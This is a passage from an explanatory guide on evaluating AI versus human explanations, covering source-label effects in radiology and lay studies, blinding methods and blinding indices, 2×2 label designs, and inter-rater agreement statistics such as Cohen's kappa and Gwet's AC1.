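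The rating questions may be part of the reason, because two of the four asked about the source by name. A radiologist who is asked how much she trusts CHEST-AI can answer with her opinion of medical AI in general, even if she thinks no less of the findings in front of her. If those two questions accounted for the whole label effect, the answers to each would have shifted by about a point, while agreement and perceived usefulness would not have changed. The four answers tended to rise and fall together, but that doesn't show that the label affected them equally.

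A rating can also change by small amounts, while accepting a diagnosis is close to a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a radiologist accepts a diagnosis whenever she is at least 60% sure of it. After looking at the film and reading the findings, she is 85% sure if she thinks a colleague wrote them and 78% sure if she thinks an AI did. She gives the AI a lower rating but accepts the diagnosis either way. The label could change her decision only when she was already close to 60%.

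Advice also directs a doctor's attention, whether or not the doctor likes or trusts its source. A doctor who has just read that a patient has a collapsed lung will look for signs of one and may stop looking for anything else. Gaube and colleagues think this anchoring may explain why so many doctors followed wrong advice under both labels.

The doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses was more informative than their opinion of the source. Both groups were significantly more confident when they were right, and doctors who followed wrong advice often felt less sure of it. So some of what experts report about themselves can be useful, even though a change in how much these doctors liked the advice was a poor guide to whether they would follow it.

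### A second experiment with no wrong advice

Two years later, many of the same researchers ran the experiment on arrows described earlier, with new doctors but the same cases and the same two labels, CHEST-AI and Dr. S. Johnson. A senior radiologist had prepared both the advice and the arrows, although the paper's title calls them "explainable AI advice."

The experiment in the 2023 paper found neither aversion to AI advice nor appreciation of it in physicians' quality ratings. With other factors held constant, the AI label raised the rating by 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.771). Radiologists rated AI-labelled advice 0.02 points higher on average, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. These results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, which would reverse the earlier result.

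The most important difference between the experiments is probably that all the advice in the second one was correct. Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings from the two experiments, using only the cases that had correct advice and no arrows:

| Average rating of correct advice | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment, with some wrong advice in other cases | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| 2023 experiment, with no wrong advice | 5.28 | 5.26 |

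Doctors who had also received bad advice from "Dr. Johnson" rated the good advice as highly as doctors who had received no bad advice, but those who had received bad advice from "CHEST-AI" rated its good advice lower. This fits earlier research in which people forgave an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. It might also explain why the label effect in 2021 looked larger among radiologists. Radiologists' ratings fell much further than other doctors' when the advice was wrong, so they probably noticed more of the mistakes.

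This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to the experiment with errors or the one without. The two groups reported similar attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, but they may have differed in other ways. A direct test would randomise both the label and the presence of errors within one experiment.

The label may have affected decisions in the second experiment. For advice without arrows, the odds that a doctor gave the correct diagnosis were about twice as high when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). The gains were not statistically significant for radiologists or other physicians analyzed separately. If the AI label simply made doctors more willing to agree with the advice, it would have made them less accurate when the advice was wrong.

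Radiologists were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from an AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to read an image differently from a human, and so treat its agreement as better confirmation. Across all the doctors, the difference was smaller (0.19 points) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

In the 2021 experiment, the label changed radiologists' ratings but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In the 2023 experiment, it did not change the ratings but may have changed the decisions. Neither experiment supports using ratings of a source to predict how often experts will follow its advice.

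There is little evidence from other experts. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a talk on eight experiments by Jennifer Logg and her colleagues. Lay people making estimates and forecasts generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But in a comparison of 70 experts with 301 lay people, the experts relied less on algorithmic advice. The experts heavily discounted any advice they received, so this wasn't simply algorithm aversion.

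In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without being told its source. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them with a label, so the beliefs may not have caused the higher ratings. Participants may instead have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they thought it was good.

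### Label swaps with lay readers

Most label experiments use lay people, who are easier to recruit in large numbers. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid online crowd workers to compare pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by an AI model. The workers chose the more readable paragraph, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument. Some saw no labels, some true labels and some swapped labels.

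In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the same three conditions to study literary style. Their human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4, by then an old model, wrote the competing versions. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which text better matched a given style, such as a telegram or Cockney slang.

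The table shows how often raters chose the text that a human had really written.

| Task and raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, crowd workers | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries, crowd workers | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion, crowd workers | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary style, 556 people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| Literary style, 13 AI models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% |

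Without labels, the crowd workers slightly preferred the AI's texts. True labels raised the human texts' share of preferences by about 15 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for human-labelled text as "over 30%", but for true labels that is a relative increase, because 64.8% is about a third more than 48.8%.

Every pair in these experiments carried both labels, so each choice was also a choice between "human" and "AI". The radiologists in the 2021 experiment each saw only one source, so they never made that choice. Crowd workers paid about 50 cents a task also have a reason to choose by label instead of comparing the texts closely, especially when two paragraphs say the same thing in slightly different words.

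Labels affected readers of the literary texts less, possibly because those texts differed more from each other. The total swing between true and swapped labels was 13.7 points, compared with 32 to 37 points among the crowd workers. One of the styles, the lipogram, bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. Of the people who saw this version with its true label, 12 of 31 chose it, compared with 6 of 33 who saw it labeled as human. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that labels have less effect on readers who can check the text against a clear rule. If so, labels might also affect experts less when they can verify an explanation's claims, such as where an abnormality is on an X-ray.

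One label credited "Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other GPT-4, so readers may have been deferring to a famous author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with two other wordings, one of which credited an "award-winning AI". But they tested these wordings only on AI models, so the author's fame may still explain the bias in people.

The results for AI models matter because researchers increasingly use language models as judges. All 13 models favoured text labelled as human, and by more than the human readers did. In a larger experiment with 14 models, swapping the labels changed which text a model chose in about a third of cases. The models' stated reasons also changed. When the human and GPT-4 Cockney versions were correctly labelled, models praised the human translation's phonetic spelling, but when the labels were swapped, one model called the same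 translation "nearly incomprehensible".

### Medical and legal advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 2,280 members of the public. Participants read the same answers to patients' questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux. Each participant was told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. The last description was true, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited and checked them.

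People rated the answers as slightly less reliable and less empathetic under the AI label than under the doctor label. In the first experiment, the gap in reliability was 0.28 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who saw the doctor label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. Answers labeled as coming from both a doctor and AI were rated as low as those labeled as coming from AI alone. The label had no effect on how easy people found the answers to understand.

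In the second experiment, participants also said they were less willing to follow advice involving an AI. But when offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% saved it under the AI label and 19.3% under the doctor label. This is another gap between what people say and what they do, although saving a link may show only curiosity. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a gap in the opposite direction, where people can rate an AI's responses above a human's and still choose the human.

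The second experiment also excluded the 9% of recruits who could not correctly name the stated source at the end, so its results describe people who noticed and remembered the label. The average effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where many people would overlook a line saying that an AI was involved.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern for legal advice. In the study, 100 lay people in Britain saw advice on 18 legal problems, half of it written by lawyers and half by GPT-4o. One group was told the true source of each answer and the other was not. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. The comparison shows whether disclosing the source affected ratings of the same texts, but it doesn't test the effect of swapping labels, because nobody saw a lawyer's answer labelled as AI or the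 reverse.

| Source of the advice | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Lawyers | 6.74 | 7.30 |

The AI's advantage disappeared once people knew the source, because their ratings of the lawyers rose by 0.56 points while their ratings of the AI rose only slightly. If the researchers had measured only the gap between the two ratings, they could have mistaken this for aversion to AI.

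The evidence that disclosure changed the gap is weak. The result was just significant (p = 0.04), but the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if disclosure had an effect as if it had none. Schneiders and colleagues ran a second experiment with 78 new participants and again found that people preferred the AI's advice when the source was hidden, but they did not repeat the condition in which the source was shown.

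### Why the effects differ in direction and size

The evidence does not show that experts are consistently more or less resistant to AI than lay people. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists rated advice half a point lower when it was labelled as AI. That difference was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the effect Reis and colleagues found among the public. Yet a similar group of radiologists showed no label effect on ratings two years later. Lay people favoured algorithms in Logg's forecasting experiments but rated them lower in the experiments on medical advice.

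One theory is that whether people prefer AI depends more on the task than on the person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 review that combined more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the review, argues that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. People tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for example, where both conditions clearly hold. Patients usually want advice tailored to them, which fits the aversion to medical AI. MIT Sloan also summarises the review.

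The theory explains the radiology results less well. It predicts aversion in both experiments, because both described CHEST-AI as equal to human experts, not better. The doctors' experience of the AI's mistakes fits the difference between the experiments better, because that experience changed while the task and the label stayed the same.

How people judge an AI also depends on the human it is compared with. It may seem less impressive beside an experienced radiologist than beside an anonymous stranger. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research suggesting that how experimenters describe the human and the algorithm changes how competent each seems, and that this may explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation.

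Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reached a similar conclusion after combining 440 results from experiments on consumers. On average, consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, but their resistance depended on the label and the subject. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this resistance is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. That is a reason for caution about the radiology experiments, which predate doctors' widespread use of language models. Radiologists who now work with AI every day may react differently to the same labels.

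Labels can also matter less than content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, lay people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026), participants found information labelled as AI-generated just as helpful as information labelled as human-written, including on topics that required knowledge of chemistry.

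Writing style can influence readers much as a label does. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, gave 285 US adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The recommendation and main reasons stayed the same. The labels varied separately, so planner-style advice could carry an AI label. Style affected people's judgements more broadly than labels did, while an expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that AI-style advice was rated about half a standard deviation higher for overall quality with an expert label than with no label, but that relabelling made little difference to advice written in an expert's style.

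The participants were lay people judging financial advice, but the same thing could happen when doctors judge written explanations. Removing the "AI-generated" label from an explanation doesn't change its tone, structure or vocabulary, so a doctor who recognises them may still guess the source and rate the explanation accordingly.

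## How blinding is done, and how to tell whether it worked

Style can reveal a text's source even without a label, so researchers who blind their raters try to make AI and human items look alike. Afterwards they check whether the raters could still tell the two apart.

### Preparing the items

Suppose researchers want radiologists to compare written explanations of the same chest X-rays, half by a radiologist and half by an AI. They remove the writers' names and any formatting that only one source uses, such as bold headings or a standard disclaimer. Then they give each explanation a random code, and someone who isn't rating keeps the key. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists scored AI answers coded R001 to R312 without seeing which model had written each one.

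Citations can reveal which AI system wrote an answer, even when its name is hidden. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in oral and facial surgery rated AI answers to questions about mouth cancer. Some of the systems could look up the German treatment guideline and others could not. In the first round, one system with the guideline cited sources in 89% of its answers, while the other systems did so in 6% to 25%. For a later round, the researchers used a program to delete the citations from every answer, and checked 50 answers by hand to make sure it had not removed any clinical content.

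Length and layout can also reveal who wrote an answer. Med-PaLM 2's answers were more than twice as long as the doctors', so raters could have identified the source of many of them by length. To make the answers more alike, researchers can set the same word limit for everyone or edit the texts afterwards.

Matching can also mean showing less of the AI's output. He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, gave cardiologists 3,495 heart ultrasound studies, each with a first estimate of how much blood the heart pumps out at each beat. Either an AI or a sonographer (a technician who performs and measures ultrasound scans) had made the estimate by tracing the heart's main chamber. The AI could trace every beat, but the cardiologists saw its tracing of only one, because a busy sonographer would trace only one. This protected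 the blinding, but the AI's full output may be more useful than the trial showed.

Researchers then shuffle the order of the explanations. If the AI's explanation always came second, a rater who recognised one would be able to identify all the rest. Researchers also don't let people who write, edit or select the items rate them, since they would recognise their own work. Vollmer and colleagues chose raters who had neither written the questions nor set up the models. In a small specialty this may not be enough, because radiologists who work together may know each other's phrasing.

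Finally, the researchers ask the raters to guess the source of each item, or of a sample of items, and ideally to give their reasons.

### How raters recognise a text anyway

In Vollmer and colleagues' study, raters correctly guessed whether an answer came from a model with access to the guideline 98.5% of the time, even though the citations had been removed. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers attribute the raters' accuracy to remaining surface cues and to guideline-based answers being more complete. The raters' sheets also contained the guideline's own answer, which would have made a close match easy to spot.

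After this result, Vollmer and colleagues stopped treating the human ratings as evidence of what the guideline had caused. They relied instead on computer records of the passages each model had retrieved, and on a language model that judged the answers without being told their source. The human raters put the gain in accuracy at 0.61 points out of 5, and the language model put it at 0.64. That similarity is mildly reassuring, but the language model read the same texts and could have responded to the same cues.

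In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians correctly identified the source of 78% of the radiation oncology answers written by clinicians and 72% of those written by an AI. They were less likely to identify a clinician's answer correctly when it was long, which suggests that they expected human answers to be short.

The structure of an argument can reveal its source too. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed 100 students pairs of answers to questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora, one by an AI and one by a real user. The AI's answer looked more human to most students in only 6.7% of pairs. The figure was 31.1% for AI answers in which a program had cut or rewritten over-explained passages, such as numbered steps and explicit transitions, while trying to keep the facts and the opinion. Researchers could disguise a medical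 explanation in the same way, but the steps may be what they want doctors to evaluate.

People use these cues even when a label tells them the source. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 US adults to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Participants were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or were told nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

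At the end, participants described how they thought the comments had been written. Some who had seen the human label suspected an AI because the comments seemed too polished or generic. Others who had seen the AI label inferred a human author from typos, emotional language or a chatty tone. Nahar and colleagues don't report how many people doubted the label they saw. They found that 82% named it correctly afterwards and that the main results were the same among those people, but people can remember a label without believing it.

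The labels had a large effect all the same, though only on bad arguments:

| Label | Comments with a fallacy | Comments without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 |

Participants who saw no label were much better at distinguishing good reasoning from bad than those who thought a human had written everything. This is a good argument for blinding, since the human label seems to have made people less critical. However, the participants were lay people reading short comments, not experts.

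### Bang's blinding index

A count of correct guesses is hard to interpret when raters can also answer "don't know". The statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index in 2004 that deals with this. Researchers calculate it separately for each true source:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose radiologists make 60 guesses about AI texts, of which 36 are correct, 12 are wrong and 12 are "don't know". The index is (36 − 12) / 60 = 0.4. It would be 1 if every guess were correct, 0 if correct and wrong guesses were equal in number, and −1 if every guess were wrong. Researchers often accept values between −0.2 and 0.2, so 0.4 would count as a failure of blinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, describe such cut-offs as ad hoc and prefer to report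 the index with its margin of error. Here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6.

The figure for AI texts means little without the figure for human texts. Here are two possible results for 60 human texts in the same study:

| Texts | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Human, if raters can tell | 12 | 36 | 12 | 0.4 |
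| Human, if raters suspect everything | 36 | 12 | 12 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the radiologists called most of the human texts AI as well. They guessed "AI" equally often for both sources, so the texts revealed nothing, although the index of 0.4 for AI texts looks like a failure. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, make this criticism and propose a single figure instead:

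simple index = share of AI texts guessed to be AI − share of human texts guessed to be AI

If the "don't know" answers are split evenly, the simple index is 70% − 30% = 0.4 when raters can tell and 70% − 70% = 0 when they suspect everything. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives a Bang's index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had a sham treatment also thought it was real, so the index of 1 doesn't show that patients could tell the treatments apart.

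"Don't know" answers can also lower the index when the texts haven't changed. If half of the radiologists who guessed right in the example, and half of those who guessed wrong, had said "don't know" instead, the index would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Petroff and colleagues describe a heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital and 72% at another said they didn't know which treatment they had received. They suspect the difference came from how staff asked the question, and they recommend making everyone guess, though some people may then refuse to answer. A compromise is to allow "don't know" and then ask for a best guess, as researchers did in a 1994 trial of statins. The undecided patients in that trial guessed "statin" about equally often whether or not they were taking one, so they really didn't know.

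In a study by He and colleagues, cardiologists guessed after each ultrasound whether the AI or a sonographer had made the estimate. They were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% of the time and unsure the rest. The published counts give a blinding index of 0.075 for the AI's estimates and 0.088 for the sonographers' (the paper's text swaps these two figures). Both are small but, with so many guesses, clearly above zero. A traced outline and a number probably give far fewer clues about who or what produced them than a paragraph does.

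A strongly negative index is also a warning. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes CaBot, an AI that writes out possible diagnoses for published cases. Five physicians compared its texts with those of the doctors who had discussed the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified only 16 of 62 texts correctly and answered "unsure" for one, which gives an overall index of (16 − 45) / 62 = −0.47. This is too far below zero to be luck, so the physicians could tell the two kinds of text apart, but they mostly mistook the AI for the human. One praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and thought the doctor's text sounded like an AI.

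A small check can miss a moderate failure of blinding. The three orthodontists guessed which of three AI models had written 30 of the answers, and were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the blinding had held. But all three raters did better than chance, and with 30 guesses each figure has a margin of error of about 18 points.

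### What a correct guess means

Correct guesses don't always mean the ratings are biased. Suppose a radiologist reads an explanation that puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung, gives it a low rating, and guesses that an AI wrote it because a colleague would not make that mistake. The guess is right, but the low rating is fair. Now suppose she recognises a phrase that chatbots overuse, guesses that an AI wrote the explanation, and lowers her rating because of that guess. Bang's index would be the same in both cases, even though only the second rating is biased.

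Patients in drug trials can also guess their treatment correctly for a legitimate reason, because they feel better. Petroff and colleagues advise asking for the guess before the treatment has had time to work. Raters can't be asked early, because they read a text's style and content together.

Researchers could test whether raters recognise the AI's texts by style or by accuracy by showing the same texts to people who know nothing about X-rays. If these people guessed the source as well as the radiologists did, style would be revealing it. Researchers could also check whether raters still recognised the AI's texts among those that a separate panel had found equally accurate.

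He et al. instead compared results according to whether the cardiologists had guessed the source correctly. On average, the cardiologists corrected the AI's estimates less than the sonographers', and the gap was about the same when they guessed correctly (0.36 percentage points) as when they guessed wrongly (0.44 points). This suggests that recognising the AI did not produce its advantage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both figures are imprecise and the cardiologists guessed after making their corrections, so a cardiologist who had just corrected a poor tracing may have based the guess on that.

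### When to ask for the guess

Asking raters to guess the source of a text before they rate it could change the rating. CaBot's evaluators guessed first, then rated CaBot's texts above the doctors' on all four measures. They had mistaken most of CaBot's texts for a doctor's, so any bias in favour of human authors would have helped the AI.

Zhang and colleagues asked the students, on the same page, which answer in each pair looked more human and which they would rather "like" or endorse. The students preferred the AI's answer in 60.4% of pairs, although they almost always picked the other one as more human, so their guesses didn't determine their preferences. But the researchers acknowledge that each question may have influenced the other. The instructions also told students to treat the two as separate judgements, which may have encouraged different answers. A comparison group that saw only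 the preference question would have shown whether guessing affected the students' preferences.

Other evidence suggests that asking raters about the source can affect their ratings, but it doesn't show in which direction. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI label lowered trust in an Airbnb host's profile only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Raters who are asked "AI or human?" learn that they are looking at a mixture. On the other hand, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that drawing attention to AI beforehand weakened a label's effect. In this survey of 3,861 British adults, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article by an average of 0.16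 points out of 5, and by less among people who had first read a short text about generative AI and answered a question about it.

It is safest to ask raters to guess the source after they have finished all their ratings, as the orthodontic researchers did by showing each rater a sample of the answers again. Raters may then base their guesses on their scores ("I didn't like this one, so it must be the AI"), but the ratings are unaffected. Raters may still wonder about the source without being asked. The doctors in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, for example, knew that a human had written one of every four answers. Researchers could measure how asking affects the ratings by having half the raters guess before rating and half afterwards, but none of these studies did.

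### Varying the text and the label separately

A source-guess check shows whether raters recognised the source, but not how much this changed their ratings. To estimate that, researchers need to know how believing that an AI wrote something affects ratings. Gaube and colleagues measured the effect of a source label in a 2021 experiment, but all the advice came from humans, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI advice was better or worse than human advice.

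A 2 × 2 design measures both effects by giving some human texts and some AI texts each label. Suppose radiologists rate explanations from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| AI text | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Comparing texts with the same label gives the text effect. The label effect compares labels on the same text, as before, but here it is the rating under the AI label minus the rating under the human label:

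text effect = 4.3 − 4.0 = 3.9 − 3.6 = +0.3

label effect = 3.6 − 4.0 = 3.9 − 4.3 = −0.4

honest-label difference = 3.9 − 4.0 = −0.1

The honest-label difference compares AI text labelled AI with human text labelled human. It is the sum of the other two effects, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Researchers who used only honest labels would conclude that the radiologists slightly preferred the human explanations, and would miss that they thought the AI's text was better.

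A real experiment on emotional support produced a similar pattern. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that labelling an AI's messages as AI makes people feel less heard. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found the AI's responses more supportive than human ones, but felt equally heard by both when the responses were accurately labelled.

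In the invented numbers, the label lowers both texts' ratings by the same amount, but real labels may not. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.82 points compared with the human label when a comment contained a fallacy, but made almost no difference when the reasoning was sound. If AI explanations contained more errors than human ones, a label could affect the two kinds of text differently, and researchers would have to report all four averages.

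The 2 × 2 results also show what imperfect blinding can do. If a rater's guess affects ratings as much as a label would, then:

difference in blinded ratings = text effect + label effect × simple index

With a simple index of 0.4, the AI's advantage would shrink from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14. If raters mostly mistook the AI's texts for human ones, as CaBot's evaluators did, the index would be about −0.5 and the advantage would grow to 0.5. A guess probably affects ratings less than a label does, because raters are less sure of it, so these figures are upper limits on the distortion. The figures hold only if raters guess from style rather than from errors in the text.

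### If experts will know that the advice comes from an AI

One objection to blinding is that experts at work usually know when their advice comes from an AI. A radiologist using a hospital's pneumonia software, for example, won't mistake its explanation for a colleague's. Blinded ratings would then be collected under conditions that rarely occur in practice.

The objection is correct if the question is how experts will receive an explanation in practice. Honestly labelled ratings measure that, and in the invented example they show that radiologists would like the AI's explanations slightly less than a colleague's. Blinded ratings test whether the explanation itself is better when its origin doesn't count for or against it. A developer needs blinded ratings to find out whether the AI's explanations contain more mistakes than a radiologist's, because a label could make raters more or less forgiving.

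The honest-label difference is also likely to go out of date sooner. If radiologists got used to AI and the label effect shrank from −0.4 to −0.1, the difference would change from −0.1 to +0.2 even though the explanations stayed the same.

Hiding the source of an explanation often matters little. When researchers compare a heat map with a written explanation from the same system, they can tell raters that both come from an AI. The label then affects both sides of the comparison, so its effect largely cancels out unless raters distrust AI more in one form than in the other. Blinding matters most when one of the explanations comes from a human or when raters have opinions about particular companies.

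Two of the four groups in the 2 × 2 design see false labels. Researchers can do this with old cases and explain the deception afterwards, but they can't tell a doctor who is treating a patient that a radiologist wrote something an AI wrote.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues had the same five doctors rate AI answers with and without knowing the source, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 each time. This doesn't show that blinding made no difference, because the two stages used different questions and, in the unblinded stage, the doctors questioned the AI systems directly, with up to ten questions per case. That is closer to how they would use AI at work, but it gave them more information than just the source of the answers.

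## How agreement between experts is calculated

Even when blinding works, two experts may prefer different explanations of the same case. If this happens often, one expert's choice doesn't reliably predict another's. Researchers therefore ask several experts to judge the same items independently and calculate inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely their judgements match.

### Percentage agreement and chance

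Suppose two radiologists each look at 100 pairs of explanations of chest X-rays. In each pair, an AI wrote one explanation and a human colleague wrote the other. The radiologists work separately and pick the better explanation without knowing who wrote it. If they pick the same explanation in 85 pairs, their percentage agreement is 85%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if their choices were unrelated. If each independently picked the AI's explanation half the time, they would still match in about 50 pairs. They would match more often if both favoured the same answer. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of two raters who each call 80% of cases "appropriate". By chance, both would say "appropriate" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and neither would in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If each called 90% of cases "appropriate", chance agreement would be 82%.

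An agreement of 85% could be far above chance or barely above it, depending on how often each rater gave each answer, so a reader needs those frequencies as well as the percentage. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* concludes that the percentage on its own "tells us nothing at all". That is too harsh, since 100% agreement does show that the raters agreed on every case.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that subtracts chance agreement. Call the observed agreement Po and the agreement expected by chance Pe. The most that two raters could achieve beyond chance is 1 − Pe, and what they did achieve is Po − Pe. Kappa is the second as a share of the first:

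kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

To find Pe, researchers need a table of both raters' choices. Here is one possible result for the two radiologists:

| | B chose AI | B chose human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose AI | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| A chose human | 6 | 40 | 46 |
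| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They agreed on 45 + 40 = 85 pairs, so Po is 0.85. A chose the AI's explanation 54% of the time and B 51% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the AI in 0.54 × 0.51 of pairs and both would choose the human in 0.46 × 0.49:

Pe = (0.54 × 0.51) + (0.46 × 0.49) = 0.50

kappa = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

In a second invented result, the radiologists again agree on 85 pairs and split 9 and 6 on the rest, but both usually prefer the AI's explanation:

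| | B chose AI | B chose human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose AI | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| A chose human | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Pe = (0.89 × 0.86) + (0.11 × 0.14) = 0.78

kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

Kappa has fallen by more than half, although the radiologists disagreed exactly as often as before.

### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases, if nearly all their answers are the same. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox, and it is common in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for the dog to breed. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because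 nearly all their answers were "yes". When the researchers altered the data to make "yes" and "no" about equally common, while keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), the statistician Kilem Gwet shows that kappa can change even when the raters' skill does not, which he considers a defect. Suppose two radiologists check written explanations for factual errors. Each correctly judges 90% of the explanations that contain an error and 90% of those that don't, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the explanations however common errors are. But by Gwet's formula, kappa is 0.64 if half the explanations contain an error and 0.25 if only 5% do.

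The lower figure is defensible, though. If 5% of the explanations contain an error, each radiologist will report an error in 14% of them, and about two thirds of those reports will be false alarms. The radiologists are as skilled as before, but their error reports are much less reliable. Kappa reflects how well ratings distinguish the items in a particular set, and items are harder to distinguish when almost all of them are alike.

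### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed another statistic, AC1, which has the same structure as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that a rater knows the right answer for some items and flips a coin for the others. When at least one of the two raters is guessing, they match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which this happens.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers are spread. If *q* is the average share of ratings that went to one of the two answers, the estimate is 4*q*(1 − *q*). It equals 1 when the answers divide evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Halving it gives:

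Pe for AC1 = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

In the second table, the radiologists chose the AI's explanation 89% and 86% of the time, so *q* is 0.875:

Pe = 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.22

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.81

In the first table, *q* is 0.525, Pe is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. The two statistics differ in the second table because its lopsided answers raise kappa's estimate of chance agreement to 0.78 and lower AC1's to 0.22.

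The case for AC1 is that it stays close to what people usually mean by agreement. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classified 125 people as having a trait or not, and agreed on 94.4% of them. Kappa was slightly below zero, while AC1 was 0.94. Gwet also simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time, in a population where 95% of people had the trait. Kappa was about 32% to 39% below the true reliability on average, and AC1 was within 1% of it.

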